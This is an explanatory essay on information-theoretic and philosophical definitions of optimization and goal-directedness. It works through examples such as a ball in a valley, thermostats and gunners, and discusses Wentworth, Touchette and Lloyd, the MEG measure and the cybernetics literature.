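The fair-coin figures match those from the word game, where the information beyond the word's length was 0.53, 0.32 and 0.08 bits. They match because mutual information is an average of divergences, one for each message the source might send. Each divergence compares what arrives when the source sends that message with what arrives overall.

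Better relays preserve much more of the signal. Suppose each station sends its signal along three separate lines, each of which flips it with probability 0.1, and the next station takes the majority value. The error rate per step falls to 0.028, and after five steps 0.46 bits remain, compared with 0.08 for a single line. If a single line flips the signal only once in a thousand times, 0.95 bits remain after five relays and about 0.01 after a thousand. Influence can therefore reach a target at a fixed distance if errors are rare enough for the length of the route, even without perfect conservation.

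### Remote code and compressed files

One reader of Wentworth's proof imagined sending a few lines of code to a remote server, where they start a superintelligence that then optimizes every aspect of the world. A small action seems to have produced a vast amount of optimization far away.

Suppose the code is 30 bits long and the reference case sends 30 random bits. Sending the right code then counts as 30 bits of optimization. The resulting change to the world can't count as more than 30 bits, because the server also exists in the reference case, where random bits would start the superintelligence about once in a billion tries. Wentworth replied that the sender would have to send more bits to choose what the superintelligence aimed at. Choosing among 1,024 possible aims would take another 10 bits. The measure reflects how selective the sender was and has little to do with how much of the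 world changed.

Another reader asked about a file that passes through one program and is later compressed by a second, so that it seems more optimized at the end than in the middle. The measure doesn't count the second program's work as the first program's optimization, because the second program also runs in the reference case. Lossless compression leaves the divergence unchanged because it gives every file its own compressed version.

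The case is harder when the first program helps the second do more. Suppose there are 128 equally likely files, and a cleaning program ensures that the file is one of the 64 tidy ones. A later program merges tidy files in groups of four and untidy files in pairs. We can measure the uncertainty about which file results by its entropy, which starts at 7 bits. The later program lowers the entropy from 6 bits to 4 if the cleaner has run, and from 7 to 5.5 if it hasn't. The gap has grown from 1 bit to 1.5, so the cleaner's effect seems to have increased with distance.

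The divergence is still 1 bit. Each of the 16 merged tidy files has probability 1/16 with the cleaner and 1/32 without it, so the cleaner still makes each one twice as likely, as it did at the start. The theorem still holds, but only for divergence. Someone who cared about the entropy of the final file could reasonably say the cleaner had achieved more at a distance than nearby.

The choice of reference distribution matters even more. Wentworth leaves it open. One might compare a trained neural network with a randomly initialized one, or the final output of a search with the first outputs it tried. A reader who considered a player's key presses in an online game objected that a game nobody is playing receives no key presses. With that reference, pressing any key counts as infinitely many bits, so the theorem sets no limit on what happens further away. The last column of the table also starts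 at infinity, although noise makes the figure finite after one relay.

The number of bits therefore depends on a comparison between two cases, not on the optimizer alone. It also doesn't depend on whether anyone wanted the result, so the formula applies in the same way to the party and to an infection that the host spreads unknowingly.

### When the optimizer can see

The theorem fails if the optimizer's actions depend on what it observes. Touchette and Lloyd's 2000 letter *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* shows why with a very simple system. A switch is equally likely to be at 0 or 1, and a controller can either leave it alone or flip it. If the controller can't see the switch, both positions remain equally likely whatever it does. If it can see the switch, it flips it only when it is at 1, so the switch always ends at 0.

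Suppose the reference is a controller that flips at random. The sighted controller also flips half the time, so there is no divergence between their outputs, but the final position of the switch differs by a full bit. Wentworth's assumption fails here because a flip has different effects under the two controllers. The sighted controller flips only when flipping produces a 0.

Engineers call control without observation open-loop and control with observation closed-loop. Touchette and Lloyd proved a limit on how much observation can help. Let X be the initial state of the system, X′ its state afterwards and C the controller's action. H stands for entropy, and ΔH = H(X) − H(X′) is the reduction that the controller achieves. Then

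ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I(X; C)

where ΔH(open) is the greatest reduction that any blind controller could achieve. Each bit of information about the system can therefore remove at most one extra bit of uncertainty. In the switch example the blind controller removes nothing, the sighted one gathers 1 bit, and it removes 1 bit.

The proof treats a sighted controller as a collection of blind ones. Consider only the occasions on which it takes a particular action c. On those occasions it does just what a blind controller would do if it always took c and the system always started in one of the corresponding states. Averaged over actions, this gives

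H(X | C) − H(X′ | C) ≤ ΔH(open)

Here H(X | C) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once we know the action. It is smaller than H(X) by I(X; C), and H(X′ | C) is no larger than H(X′). Substituting these into the inequality gives the limit.

Touchette and Lloyd note that a controller can do without information if it can use processes that bring many initial states to the same final state. For example, a ball that starts at one of eight equally likely marks and always comes to rest at the bottom of the valley loses 3 bits of entropy without anyone observing it.

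In chaotic systems, by contrast, small uncertainties keep growing. If the uncertainty about a system's position doubles at every step, a controller has to gain at least 1 bit about the position per step to stop the uncertainty from growing. A controller that keeps observing such a system can hold it near a target, which a single push at the start can't do. Continual observation may therefore matter more than a strong initial signal when the target is distant and the environment is chaotic.

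The limit can fail to show whether a system uses information, because entropy doesn't depend on which outcome occurs. Suppose a helmsman faces a current that is equally likely to run left or right. Steering against it brings the boat into harbour, steering with it puts the boat on the rocks, and dropping anchor leaves the boat where it is. A blind helmsman can remove all uncertainty about where the boat will end up by always dropping anchor. The inequality therefore allows that a helmsman who always reaches harbour has observed nothing, even though he must observe the current to know which way to steer. Touchette and Lloyd describe reducing entropy as a prerequisite for control, and say that control requires more.

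A better comparison for this case is with a helmsman who steers left and right equally often but ignores the current. This substitute reaches harbour half the time, so the real helmsman's success counts as 1 bit. Wentworth's theorem applies again, provided the starting layer contains both the state X and the action C. X and C are correlated for the real helmsman and independent for the substitute. The divergence between the two cases equals I(X; C), by the definition of mutual information, and everything after the starting layer works the same way in both. So the advantage of observing the current, measured in bits at any later layer, can't exceed the information that the action carries about the state.

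### One bit that opens a lock

In 2023 Wentworth asked how many extra bits of optimization a system could gain by observing one bit. *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* (dr s, 2023) explains that it could gain arbitrarily many. Its example is a rule that works like a lock. If the first part of an action matches the observation, the rule copies the rest of the action to the target.

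Suppose the lock has a random 20-bit password and the rest of the action is a million-bit message. Someone who guesses the password succeeds about once in a million attempts, so on average about 1 bit of the message arrives per attempt. Someone who has seen the password delivers all million bits every time. The gain is large even if the password is only one bit long. Guessing then works half the time and delivers about 500,000 bits on average, so seeing that one bit adds another 500,000. A longer message would make the gain larger.

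This doesn't contradict Touchette and Lloyd's limit of one extra bit per bit observed, because the two results measure different things. Wentworth asked how many outcomes a system can choose among. He imagined giving the system a random goal and counted how many bits of that goal someone could recover from the outcome. The million bits come from the sender's choice of message, and the password only determines whether they arrive.

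The large gain disappears if we fix one message. A sender who knows the 20-bit password always produces that message, while one who tries passwords at random produces it once in 2²⁰ attempts. The difference is 20 bits, exactly the information in the password.

The entropy limit also holds, because its blind baseline is so high. Touchette and Lloyd's longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, defines the baseline as the most entropy a blind controller could remove under the most favorable distribution of initial states. In one possible distribution, the password is always the same and the target holds a million random bits. A blind controller that always uses that password can replace those bits with a fixed message, removing a million bits of entropy. The baseline is therefore at least a million bits, and a sighted controller that also removes a million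 bits doesn't exceed it.

If we instead gave both controllers the same random password, the inequality would be false, because the blind one would remove almost no entropy and the sighted one would remove a million bits after observing only 20. The theorem therefore depends on the favourable starting distribution, but that distribution also makes the limit easier to satisfy and so less useful for detecting information in real systems.

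The lock also shows that information beyond the current state matters. Someone who finds a bank password but has never heard of banks can't do much with it. The holder also has to know what the lock does, and somebody has to have built the lock. In discussing what the extra bits require, dr s used a toy world made of a single tape of bits, where these background rules have to be stated explicitly.

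Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers*, calculated how much a successful policy reveals about an environment's rules for moving between states. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. They considered environments with n states and m actions, and assumed that every possible set of rules for moving between states was equally likely beforehand. If a deterministic policy is optimal for some reward that varies between states, observing the policy provides exactly n log₂ m bits about the environment. With 10 states and 4 actions, that is 20 bits.

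The figure is the number of bits needed to specify the policy, since choosing one of m actions in each of n states gives mⁿ possible policies. The calculation assumes that each policy is equally likely to be the best one before the environment is known, so learning which is best conveys log₂ mⁿ bits. Real environments are more regular than this, and real systems are rarely exactly optimal, so the figure doesn't apply to them directly. The calculation doesn't depend on where the reward lies. A policy that is optimal for keeping the system itself in a particular state provides as much information about the environment as one that is optimal for something far away.

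## Does requiring a distant target exclude the ball?

A rock is an easy case for the external-target requirement because nothing much happens to it. A ball in a valley is harder, since it moves to a particular place and returns there after a push. Its resting place may also count as distant. The commenter aysja pointed out that bacteria follow chemicals right next to them. Wentworth answered that things like humans and bacteria mostly optimize their own future state, which is far from their present decisions in space or time. If a bacterium's state a minute from now counts as distant from the bacterium, so does a ball's from the ball.

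So we can't exclude the ball just because it settles only its own position. We need to show that its earlier state doesn't steer its later one.

### The ball and its own future

A small model, which is not Wentworth's, is enough to check this. Let x(t) be the ball's position at step t, and let m be the position of the valley's lowest point. At each step the ball covers half the remaining distance to the bottom, and random jolts move it a little:

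x(t + 1) = m + 0.5 (x(t) − m) + noise

The noise has variance 0.01, so a typical jolt moves the ball 0.1 units. The starting position follows a bell curve centered on the bottom with variance 1, so the ball typically starts about one unit from it.

Suppose the valley stays where it is. The effect of the starting position halves at every step, so after n steps it contributes a variance of 0.25ⁿ to the ball's position. The jolts contribute 0.01 × (1 + 0.25 + … + 0.25ⁿ⁻¹), because the effects of earlier jolts shrink too. For bell-curve variables, the mutual information is

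I(x(0); x(n)) = ½ log₂ (1 + variance from the start ÷ variance from the jolts)

After one step the ratio is 0.25 ÷ 0.01 = 25, which gives 2.35 bits. This falls to 1.29, 0.57, 0.19 and 0.05 bits after two, three, four and five steps. After ten steps, the ball's position provides about 0.00005 bits of information on where it began.

The number of bits of optimization falls in the same way. Suppose someone starts the ball exactly one unit to the right of the bottom, and the reference case is a ball that starts one unit to the left. The divergence between the two cases is 72 bits after one step and 0.2 bits after five.

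Wentworth proposed counting only what reaches distant variables as a system's actions. Under that definition, the requirement excludes the ball, because its starting position has almost no effect on its position five steps later. The requirement also excludes the ball if the boundary is drawn around the ball and the valley together, as Flint does, because the model then contains nothing outside that system for it to steer.

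Oddly, the same feature that makes the ball an optimizing system for Flint disqualifies it for Wentworth. Many starting points lead to one end point, so the information about the start disappears.

Looking only at starting positions would also disqualify some better optimizers. If Flint's robot carries the ball to the bottom and corrects for every jolt on the way, the ball's final position contains even less information about where it started than it would without the robot. Similarly, if a determined host will hold a party on Saturday whatever goes wrong on Monday, you can infer little about Monday's troubles from the party. You can still infer something about the host's goal, because a different goal would have led to a different Saturday.

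The exclusion also depends on noise. Without noise, the ball would keep approaching the bottom but never reach it, and a perfectly precise measurement of its position would always reveal where it started. Reducing the noise variance from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises the information left about the starting point after five steps from 0.05 bits to 1.53. Less noise only delays the loss, though, because even at the lower variance just 0.005 bits remain after ten steps.

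A landscape with two valleys is a more serious problem. *The ground of optimization* allows for a ball that may settle in any of several low points, all of which belong to the target set. Suppose a high ridge separates two valleys, and the ball is equally likely to start on either side. As long as the ridge remains, the ball's final position shows which side it started on. Its early position therefore does affect its distant future, but only because the landscape preserves one bit about where it started indefinitely. The ball doesn't seem any more like an agent than it would in a landscape with one valley.

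### The valley as the system

The boundary can also be drawn so that the valley is the system and the ball is part of its surroundings. Suppose the bottom of the valley is equally likely to be in any of four places, one unit apart. Wherever the bottom is, the ball starts around the middle of the four places, with variance 1.

After one step, the ball's position carries about 0.6 bits of information about where the bottom is. After five steps, it carries almost all of the 2 bits needed to pick out one of four places. By then the ball typically stays within about 0.12 units of the bottom, and the possible bottoms are one unit apart, so an observer would hardly ever confuse two of them. The information stays near 2 bits for as long as the valley lasts.

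The valley also has a large effect by Bird Concept's test, which compares what happens with and without an object. A ball stays wherever someone puts it on flat, still ground, but ends up close to one point in the valley. With the flat ground as the reference and the starting positions centred on the valley's bottom, the valley's effect on the ball is 2.4 bits of optimization.

So the valley steers the ball, which is outside it, towards a narrow range of positions, and continues to do so at distant times and when the ball is pushed. The external-target requirement therefore excludes the ball as an optimizer but not the valley.

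Suppose a thermostat heats or cools a room to halve the gap between the room's temperature and the dial setting every minute, while draughts add small random changes. If x is the temperature and m is the setting, the room obeys the same equation as the ball. A dial with four suitably spaced settings has 2 bits of influence on the room, just as a valley with four possible positions has on the ball. Any measure calculated from the equation alone must therefore give the valley and the thermostat the same score.

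One could argue that the valley doesn't really act at a distance because it is always in contact with the ball, but that argument would exclude the thermostat too. The argument is partly right, since the valley has a lasting influence only because it stays in place and keeps acting. If we move it to one of its four positions for a single step and then return it to a standard place, the ball's position at the fifth step carries only about 0.06 bits of information about where the valley had been. The same is true of the thermostat. If someone turns the dial for a minute and then turns it back, the room soon returns to its usual temperature.

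### What a thermostat has and a valley lacks

Most people would still say a thermostat is more like an agent than a valley is, partly because a thermostat has a sensor.

The thermostat responds to the state of the room, but this doesn't distinguish it from the ball, because the force on the ball also depends on where the ball is. The slope pushes it toward the bottom from either side. In Touchette and Lloyd's terms, the force carries information about the ball's position, much as a controller's action does. The difference is that a thermostat's reading can be wrong. If you hold a lit match under the sensor, the heating will stay off while the room gets cold. The valley has no separate part that registers where the ball is, so it has no reading that could be wrong. The philosopher Ernest Nagel made a similar independence between variables a condition for goal-directed behaviour.

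Turning a dial is also much easier than moving a valley, so the thermostat does better on Flint's measure of retargetability. But a system can be retargetable without having a sensor. For example, a chute might fork halfway down, with a small hinged flap at the fork that sends balls released anywhere above it into the left-hand bin. Turning the flap sends them all into the right-hand bin instead. That change is tiny compared with the distance the balls travel, but the chute is still not much like an agent.

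The thermostat can also overcome some disturbances that the valley can't. Suppose a steady wind adds 0.2 to the ball's position at every step. In the model, the ball settles 0.4 units from the bottom, where the slope and the wind balance, and stays there until the wind drops. A thermostat that followed the same equation would be just as far off in cold weather. But an ordinary thermostat, which switches a heater on and off, keeps the heater on for longer when the weather is colder. This holds the room near the setting until it is so cold that the heater runs all the time.

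This advantage is limited, because an ordinary thermostat can't mend its own heater or close a window. The thermostat is only slightly further along than the ball on Flint's gradient, which runs from the ball to the robot.

All of these differences concern how a system produces its effects. The target's location doesn't distinguish the valley from the thermostat, because the ball is outside the valley and the room's temperature is outside the dial.

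### A valley the size of a galaxy

A stricter standard of distance might exclude a valley, which affects only the balls in it, but it seems not to exclude a black hole. Most of the stars in a galaxy orbit its central black hole, and they fall in only if something takes away their orbital energy, as friction does for a ball. If this eventually happened to all of them, the black hole would have gathered matter from across thousands of light years into a tiny region. If someone moved one of the stars, it would still end up in the same place.

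A commenter on *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* offered the black hole as a counterexample to the theorem that Wentworth hoped for. A black hole has the same relation to its galaxy as a valley has to its ball, so the problem remains even when the distances are enormous. A star that falls in also becomes part of the black hole, so the target is outside the system only until the system reaches it.

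### Learning which world one is in

Requiring learning is one way to exclude valleys and black holes without mentioning location. Vanessa Kosoy does this in the review that accompanies *The ground of optimization*. Her formula is "agency = optimization + learning", where learning means finding out which of many possible worlds one is in. She says all of reinforcement learning theory is based on this idea, and that both Shane Legg's definition of intelligence and her own include it.

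Suppose an electrician may have wired a heating system backwards, so that "heat" cools the room and "cool" heats it. An ordinary thermostat works well if the wiring is correct, but with reversed wiring it makes a cold room colder, and cools it harder as the temperature falls. A controller that learns could run "heat" for a minute and swap the two commands if the temperature dropped. It would need to learn only one bit about its world, but without that bit it would fail in half of the possible cases.

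The valley also fails this kind of test. If we turn it upside down into a hill, the ball rolls away, and the hill does not change as a result.

But we have to choose the class of worlds carefully. A ball reaches the bottom of its valley on the Earth, the Moon or Mars, although gravity differs between them. It succeeds in all three worlds without learning anything, because rolling downhill works in each. Success across a range of worlds is evidence of learning only if no fixed way of responding would have succeeded in every one. The thermostat case meets this condition because a cold room requires opposite commands under the two kinds of wiring.

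Flint could reply that the wiring is part of the system's configuration, so a controller that works with both kinds of wiring has a larger basin of attraction. Kosoy used the same reasoning to argue that his clause about perturbations was redundant. I think the reply is correct, but learning still matters, because the size of a basin doesn't show whether a system reaches the target because it has learned something or because what it doesn't know makes no difference.

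The working hypothesis in *towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* turns Kosoy's idea into a claim about an agent's internal parts. An agent would have a world-model, a planning module and some representation of its values, none of which a valley has. The world-model starts with no information about which world the agent is in and updates as observations arrive. The planning module uses it to predict the results of possible actions, and the values determine which result the agent prefers.

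Requiring learning excludes valleys, but it also excludes ordinary thermostats and Flint's square-root program. That is acceptable in a definition of agency, which is what Kosoy was offering, but less so in a definition of optimization, because finding a square root is one of the clearest examples of optimization we have.

### Measuring goal-directedness

A more recent approach measures how well we can predict what a system does by assuming it has a goal. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) call this measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. They took the idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour.

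Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of squares, with cheese equally likely to be on its left or its right. The mouse can see where the cheese is and moves left or right. To calculate MEG, we choose a decision variable, here the mouse's move, and a utility function, here +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. We then ask what a mouse with that goal would do.

The answer depends on how competent the mouse is, so MEG allows for every level of competence. For each average utility that the mouse could achieve, we take the most random policy that achieves it. This avoids assuming anything about the mouse beyond its goal and its level of success. Among all these policies, we choose the one that best predicts the real mouse, and compare its predictions with pure chance:

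MEG = maximum over π* of E[ log π*(move | what the mouse sees) − log (1 ÷ number of possible moves) ]

Here π* is one of the most-random policies, and E is the average over what the real mouse sees and does. If there are several decisions, we add up their scores.

Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best-fitting policy does the same, and its average log-probability is −0.50. Guessing at random gives −0.69, so the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two moves. These figures use natural logarithms, so they are in nats, and 0.69 nats is one bit.

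MacDermott and colleagues proved that the score is zero if the decision can't affect the variables that determine the utility, and that it stays the same if we multiply all the utilities by a nonzero number or add a constant to them. Because the multiplier can be negative, a mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69. The score measures how unlikely it is that the mouse's performance, good or bad, is an accident.

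MEG doesn't exclude the ball. Suppose we toss a coin to decide whether to release a ball to the left or the right of the bottom, and treat the direction it rolls as its decision. A ball that always rolls to the bottom has the same probabilities as a mouse that always finds the cheese, so it also scores 0.69. MEG compares the hypothesis that a system has a goal with pure chance, and the ball does far better than chance. It doesn't compare that hypothesis with "balls roll downhill", which would predict the ball's motion equally well. MacDermott and colleagues mention an earlier method, by Laurent Orseau and others, that estimates the probability that a system is a goal-directed agent and not "just a device". That kind of comparison seems better suited to the ball.

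### Experiments on a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tested their algorithms in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without entering the cliff squares along the top row. It receives +10 on the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere. At each step, with probability 0.3, wind carries the agent one square further up than its chosen move would.

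In the first experiment, the agent followed the best policy but acted at random a certain fraction of the time. The researchers calculated MEG for the real reward and for an unknown goal. They estimated the unknown goal by training a small neural network to find the utility function that best predicted the agent's actions.

| Fraction of random actions | MEG for the real reward | MEG for an unknown goal |
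|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.09 |

Both scores fall nearly to zero as the behaviour becomes more random, as they should. The scores in the first column are surprisingly low even when only a tenth of the actions are random. A likely reason is that the best-fitting policy must earn the same average reward as the agent. An agent that occasionally moves onto the cliff earns much less than a perfect one, so the policy that matches its average reward is much more random than the agent.

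In the second experiment, the agent always acted optimally, but the researchers enlarged the goal from one square to two, three and four. The score for the real reward was 37.8 with one square, then 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9. The researchers interpret the fall as showing that doing well is weaker evidence of deliberate optimization when more policies do well, although the score rose again at four squares. The score for an unknown goal stayed between 32 and 36, because the agent always headed for the nearest part of the goal and so looked as if it was aiming for a smaller goal.

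With a single goal square, the unknown-goal score was 34.3, lower than the 37.8 for the real reward. The true maximum couldn't be lower if the unknown goals included the real one. The researchers warn that their algorithm may not find the best utility function and generally gives only a lower bound, which may explain the gap. Both experiments were small and run on a laptop, and neither varied the target's distance. Interest in such measures has continued. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) cites MEG and a 2025 evaluation of how goal-directed large language models are.

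### Why nearer targets score at least as high

The result that bears most directly on distance is a theorem. Suppose a set of variables S lies between the decisions D and a target T, and screens them off from each other, so that once you know S, learning about D tells you nothing more about T. Then

MEG towards T ≤ MEG towards S

The proof uses the same averaging as the dynamic-programming objection to Wentworth. For any utility function over T, we give each value of S the average utility that follows from it:

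u_S(s) = Σ P(T = t | S = s) u_T(t)

Because S screens off the decisions, these averages don't depend on the policy. Every policy therefore has the same expected utility under u_S as under u_T, and the most-random policies are the same for both. So for any goal about T, some goal about S predicts the decisions equally well. As MacDermott and colleagues put it, an agent that is goal-directed towards next week must also be goal-directed towards tomorrow.

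An optimizer can score lower towards a nearer variable than towards a distant one. For example, the mouse's position comes between its move and the cheese. A mouse that always finds the cheese ends up on the left and right equally often, so no preference between left and right predicts its moves better than chance. Its score is therefore zero towards its position alone, but 0.69 towards the cheese. The theorem doesn't apply because S would also have to include the cheese's location to screen off the move from the outcome.

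The theorem means that a high score for a distant target can never show that the target is distant rather than near. But it also gives a reason to consider more distant targets. The nearest possible target is the system's own action, and MacDermott and colleagues point out that every deterministic policy has the maximum score towards its own actions if we allow enough utility functions. We therefore can't use that score to distinguish deterministic systems that have goals from those that don't. If each layer screens off the ones before it, moving the target further away can only lower the score or leave it unchanged, so some systems may score below the maximum.

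The host can choose the reliable baker, the unreliable baker or nobody. A host who always orders from the unreliable baker scores log 3, or 1.10 nats, towards the choice of baker, but zero towards the cake, because no goal about the cake makes that order more likely than one in three. A host who always orders from the reliable baker scores 1.10 nats towards both. The cake, which is the more distant target, therefore distinguishes between two hosts who score the same towards the choice of baker.

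However, MEG doesn't settle how much influence on a distant target is enough. If whistling on the way to work makes a cake very slightly more likely than humming does, then a host who always whistles gets the maximum score with respect to the cake. Because rescaling the utilities doesn't change the score, raising the chance by one in a thousand scores as high as complete control.

Requiring a distant target also doesn't help if no information is lost on the way. The extreme case is Leon Lang's laser, which sends the text of the Bible into empty space. If the distant light is an exact copy of what the laser sent, a utility function that rewards only that text predicts the laser perfectly, and a laser that always sends it gets the maximum score. A jammed laser that repeats a meaningless pattern forever also gets the maximum score. The measure correctly gives zero to a laser driven by random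 noise, but it doesn't distinguish the jammed laser from one whose owner chose the text.

The cake was informative because three choices led to only two outcomes, not because Saturday is a long way from Monday. If the host puts Monday's receipt in a drawer, it will still show the baker's name on Saturday. A host who always orders from the unreliable baker scores 1.10 again when that receipt is the target.

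## How did earlier theories of purpose treat the goal's location?

Philosophers of science were arguing about the ball in the valley by the 1960s, before alignment researchers took it up, usually in the form of a pendulum or a marble in a bowl. The theories it challenged grew out of wartime work on gunnery. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build an anti-aircraft predictor, which would use tracking data to forecast where an aircraft would be when a shell reached it. With the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, they later wrote a general account of purpose that helped to found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

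### A goal that includes the seeker

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) calls behaviour purposeful if one can interpret it as directed to a goal, which it defines as "a final condition in which the behaving object reaches a definite correlation" in time or space with another object or event.

On the 1943 definition, a goal is a condition that relates the system to a second object or event, not an object itself. A torpedo's goal is to be where the ship is, and that condition includes the torpedo. A system that merely settled into some internal state would have no goal. But the system needn't change the second object. A moth that flies to a lamp and stays there has reached a definite relation to the lamp without affecting it. The definition therefore requires only that a system steer itself relative to something outside it, whereas Wentworth asks whether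 the system steers something outside itself.

Rosenblueth and colleagues vary this wording. When they introduce negative feedback, in which a system's remaining error controls what it does next, they write of "signals from the goal", as if the goal were an object such as the lamp. Near the end of the paper, they describe the error as the difference between the object's present state and the final state interpreted as its purpose. This description mentions no second object, so it better suits a thermostat, which never moves into a new position relative to anything.

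"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) reserves the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour that feedback guides while it is going on. A snake's strike at a frog is purposeful but not teleological, because it is over before a nerve impulse from the eye could correct it. The paper still holds that attaining any goal requires signals from that goal at some time. The snake meets this condition, since it sees the frog before it strikes. A machine set to hit a light it can't detect does not, because the only signals from the goal went to whoever aimed the machine.

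The ball satisfies their definition of a goal because it ends in a definite spatial relation to the lowest point of the valley. They exclude it at an earlier step, by applying "purposeful" only to active behaviour, in which the object itself supplies the energy for what it does. A thrown stone is passive because its energy came from the thrower, and the ball's energy likewise came from whatever raised it onto the slope.

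This step excludes too much. Rosenblueth and colleagues also class a soaring bird as passive, because the energy it uses stays in the air around it. A vulture gliding towards a carcass would therefore not count as purposeful, although one flapping towards it could. Whether the energy comes from inside the system also depends on where we draw the boundary. If we count the ball, the valley and the Earth as one system, the energy of the fall comes from inside it.

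### Searching for what isn't there

The philosopher Richard Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, complained that the paper he was criticizing used the word "correlation" only once and never defined it. The word ordinarily means only that two things are mutually related, which is true of almost any two things. He also noted that if behaviour is defined as any change of an object with respect to its surroundings, a perfectly still object "behaves" whenever the things around it move. For example, a rock on a beach behaves each time a wave comes in.

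Taylor's more serious worry was how to tell which state is the goal. A torpedo may hit a ship, explode and leave its fragments on the seabed. Why was its goal to reach the ship and not the seabed? He suggested that it is hard to identify the goal of any inanimate process without tacitly bringing in human purposes.

In *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener replied that Taylor seemed to "emphatically object" to almost everything in their paper. They also complained that he had offered no account of purpose himself. Taylor accepted this rebuke but denied that it weakened his criticisms, and he proposed an account based on desires and beliefs. The beliefs could be tacit, like that of a man who sits down without wondering whether the chair will hold him. The exchange appeared in a single issue of *Philosophy of Science* (1950).

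An account based on beliefs has the advantage that beliefs can be false. People have searched for the fountain of youth, which doesn't exist, so their purpose can't depend on standing in some relation to it or receiving signals from it. Israel Scheffler pressed this objection in his 1959 essay *Thoughts on Teleology*, and philosophers call it the problem of the missing goal-object. A cat waiting at an empty mousehole raises the same problem. Saying that the cat would catch a mouse if one appeared doesn't solve it, because the cat would also drink cream if somebody put down a saucer, and it isn't waiting for cream.

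Wentworth's use of variables deals with part of this problem. Whether there is a cake on Saturday is a variable with two values, and it has one of them even if nobody bakes anything, so a host can aim at a cake that never exists. The fountain is harder because nothing the searcher does changes the chance of drinking from it, so on a causal graph of the real world the searcher isn't steering that variable. MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness would also score the search zero for that goal. To describe the search by its purpose, we have to draw the graph that the searcher believes in, where the fountain can be any distance away.

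### The gunner and the aircraft

Gerd Sommerhoff (*Analytical Biology*, 1950) defined purposeful behaviour without requiring signals from a goal. His definition uses a relation he called directive correlation, in which an earlier variable, the coenetic variable, affects both the system's response and the state of the environment. As this variable changes, the response and the environment must change together so that each matching pair produces the goal condition and mismatched pairs do not.

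Suppose a gunner's shell takes five seconds to reach an aircraft crossing the sky. In that time, the aircraft travels 400, 500 or 600 metres if its speed is 80, 100 or 120 metres per second. The shell has to burst within 20 metres of the aircraft. The table shows by how many metres each shot misses.

| Aircraft's speed | Aim 400 m ahead | Aim 500 m ahead | Aim 600 m ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 m/s | 0 | 100 | 200 |
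| 100 m/s | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 120 m/s | 200 | 100 | 0 |

The coenetic variable is the aircraft's speed when the gunner first sights it. It determines where the aircraft is heading and, through the gunner's eyes and training, how far ahead the gunner aims. A gunner who judges speed correctly always picks the aim with a zero in its row. All other combinations miss, so the gunner's aim is directively correlated with the aircraft's course.

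A gun fixed at 500 metres will bring down every aircraft that flies at 100 metres per second. Those hits involve no directive correlation, because the aim doesn't vary with the speed. The correlation also covers only disturbances that affect both the aim and the aircraft's position. If the pilot turns after the gun has fired, the aircraft's position changes but the aim can't.

The calculation for the helmsman and the current applies here too. If the three speeds are equally likely, always hitting counts as log₂ 3, or 1.58, bits of optimization compared with a gunner who uses the three aims equally often but ignores the aircraft.

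Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, restated Sommerhoff's idea with a hunter shooting at a pheasant. The disturbances include the bird's angle of flight, the hunter's posture, the wind and the light. Let D be the set of possible disturbances and G the set of good outcomes. For a disturbance d, let φ(d) be the resulting state of the bird and gun, ρ(d) the regulator's response, and ψ the rule that turns a response and a state into an outcome. The regulator is good if

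ψ(ρ(d), φ(d)) is in G for every d in D

The formula leaves out Sommerhoff's requirement that mismatched pairs fail. If every possible outcome is good, any regulator satisfies the formula, including one that does nothing. Sommerhoff's version is better here because it counts a response as directed only if a different response would have mattered.

For their main theorem, Conant and Ashby switched to a standard by which the best regulators make the entropy of the outcome as low as possible. A gunner who always misses by exactly 200 metres is perfect by that standard. They proved that the simplest of the best regulators has a fixed response to each state of the system it regulates, and they called such a regulator a model of the system. In this weak sense of "model", a slope would be a model of the ball, because it exerts a fixed force on the ball at each position.

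Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) note that artificial life researchers have built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model. They show that an observer can still interpret any agent that succeeds at a regulation task as having beliefs about its environment and updating them in response to its senses. If every successful agent can be interpreted this way, we learn little about how a system works inside from being able to ascribe beliefs to it.

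### What has to be outside, on Sommerhoff's account

In directive correlation, the goal can lie inside the system pursuing it, although the gunner's goal lies outside the gunner. Conant and Ashby's biological example is a cow keeping its blood warm. Icy air draws heat from the cow's body and stimulates the nerves in its skin, and the cow generates more heat. The coenetic variable is the cold air. The heat generated must match the heat lost, and the goal condition is a steady temperature in the cow's blood. Ashby called such internal quantities essential variables.

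In both cases the regulator has to cope with something it doesn't control. The challenge comes from outside the response, whether the goal is a distant aircraft or the cow's own blood.

The cow also shows why Sommerhoff's account of purpose did not need feedback. A controller in the cow's brain corrects errors in blood temperature, but only after the blood has begun to cool. The skin detects the cause of the cooling, so the body can respond before there is any error. Conant and Ashby therefore considered control by error a primitive method, to be used when the better one fails. Rosenblueth and colleagues had treated control by error as the defining feature of teleology.

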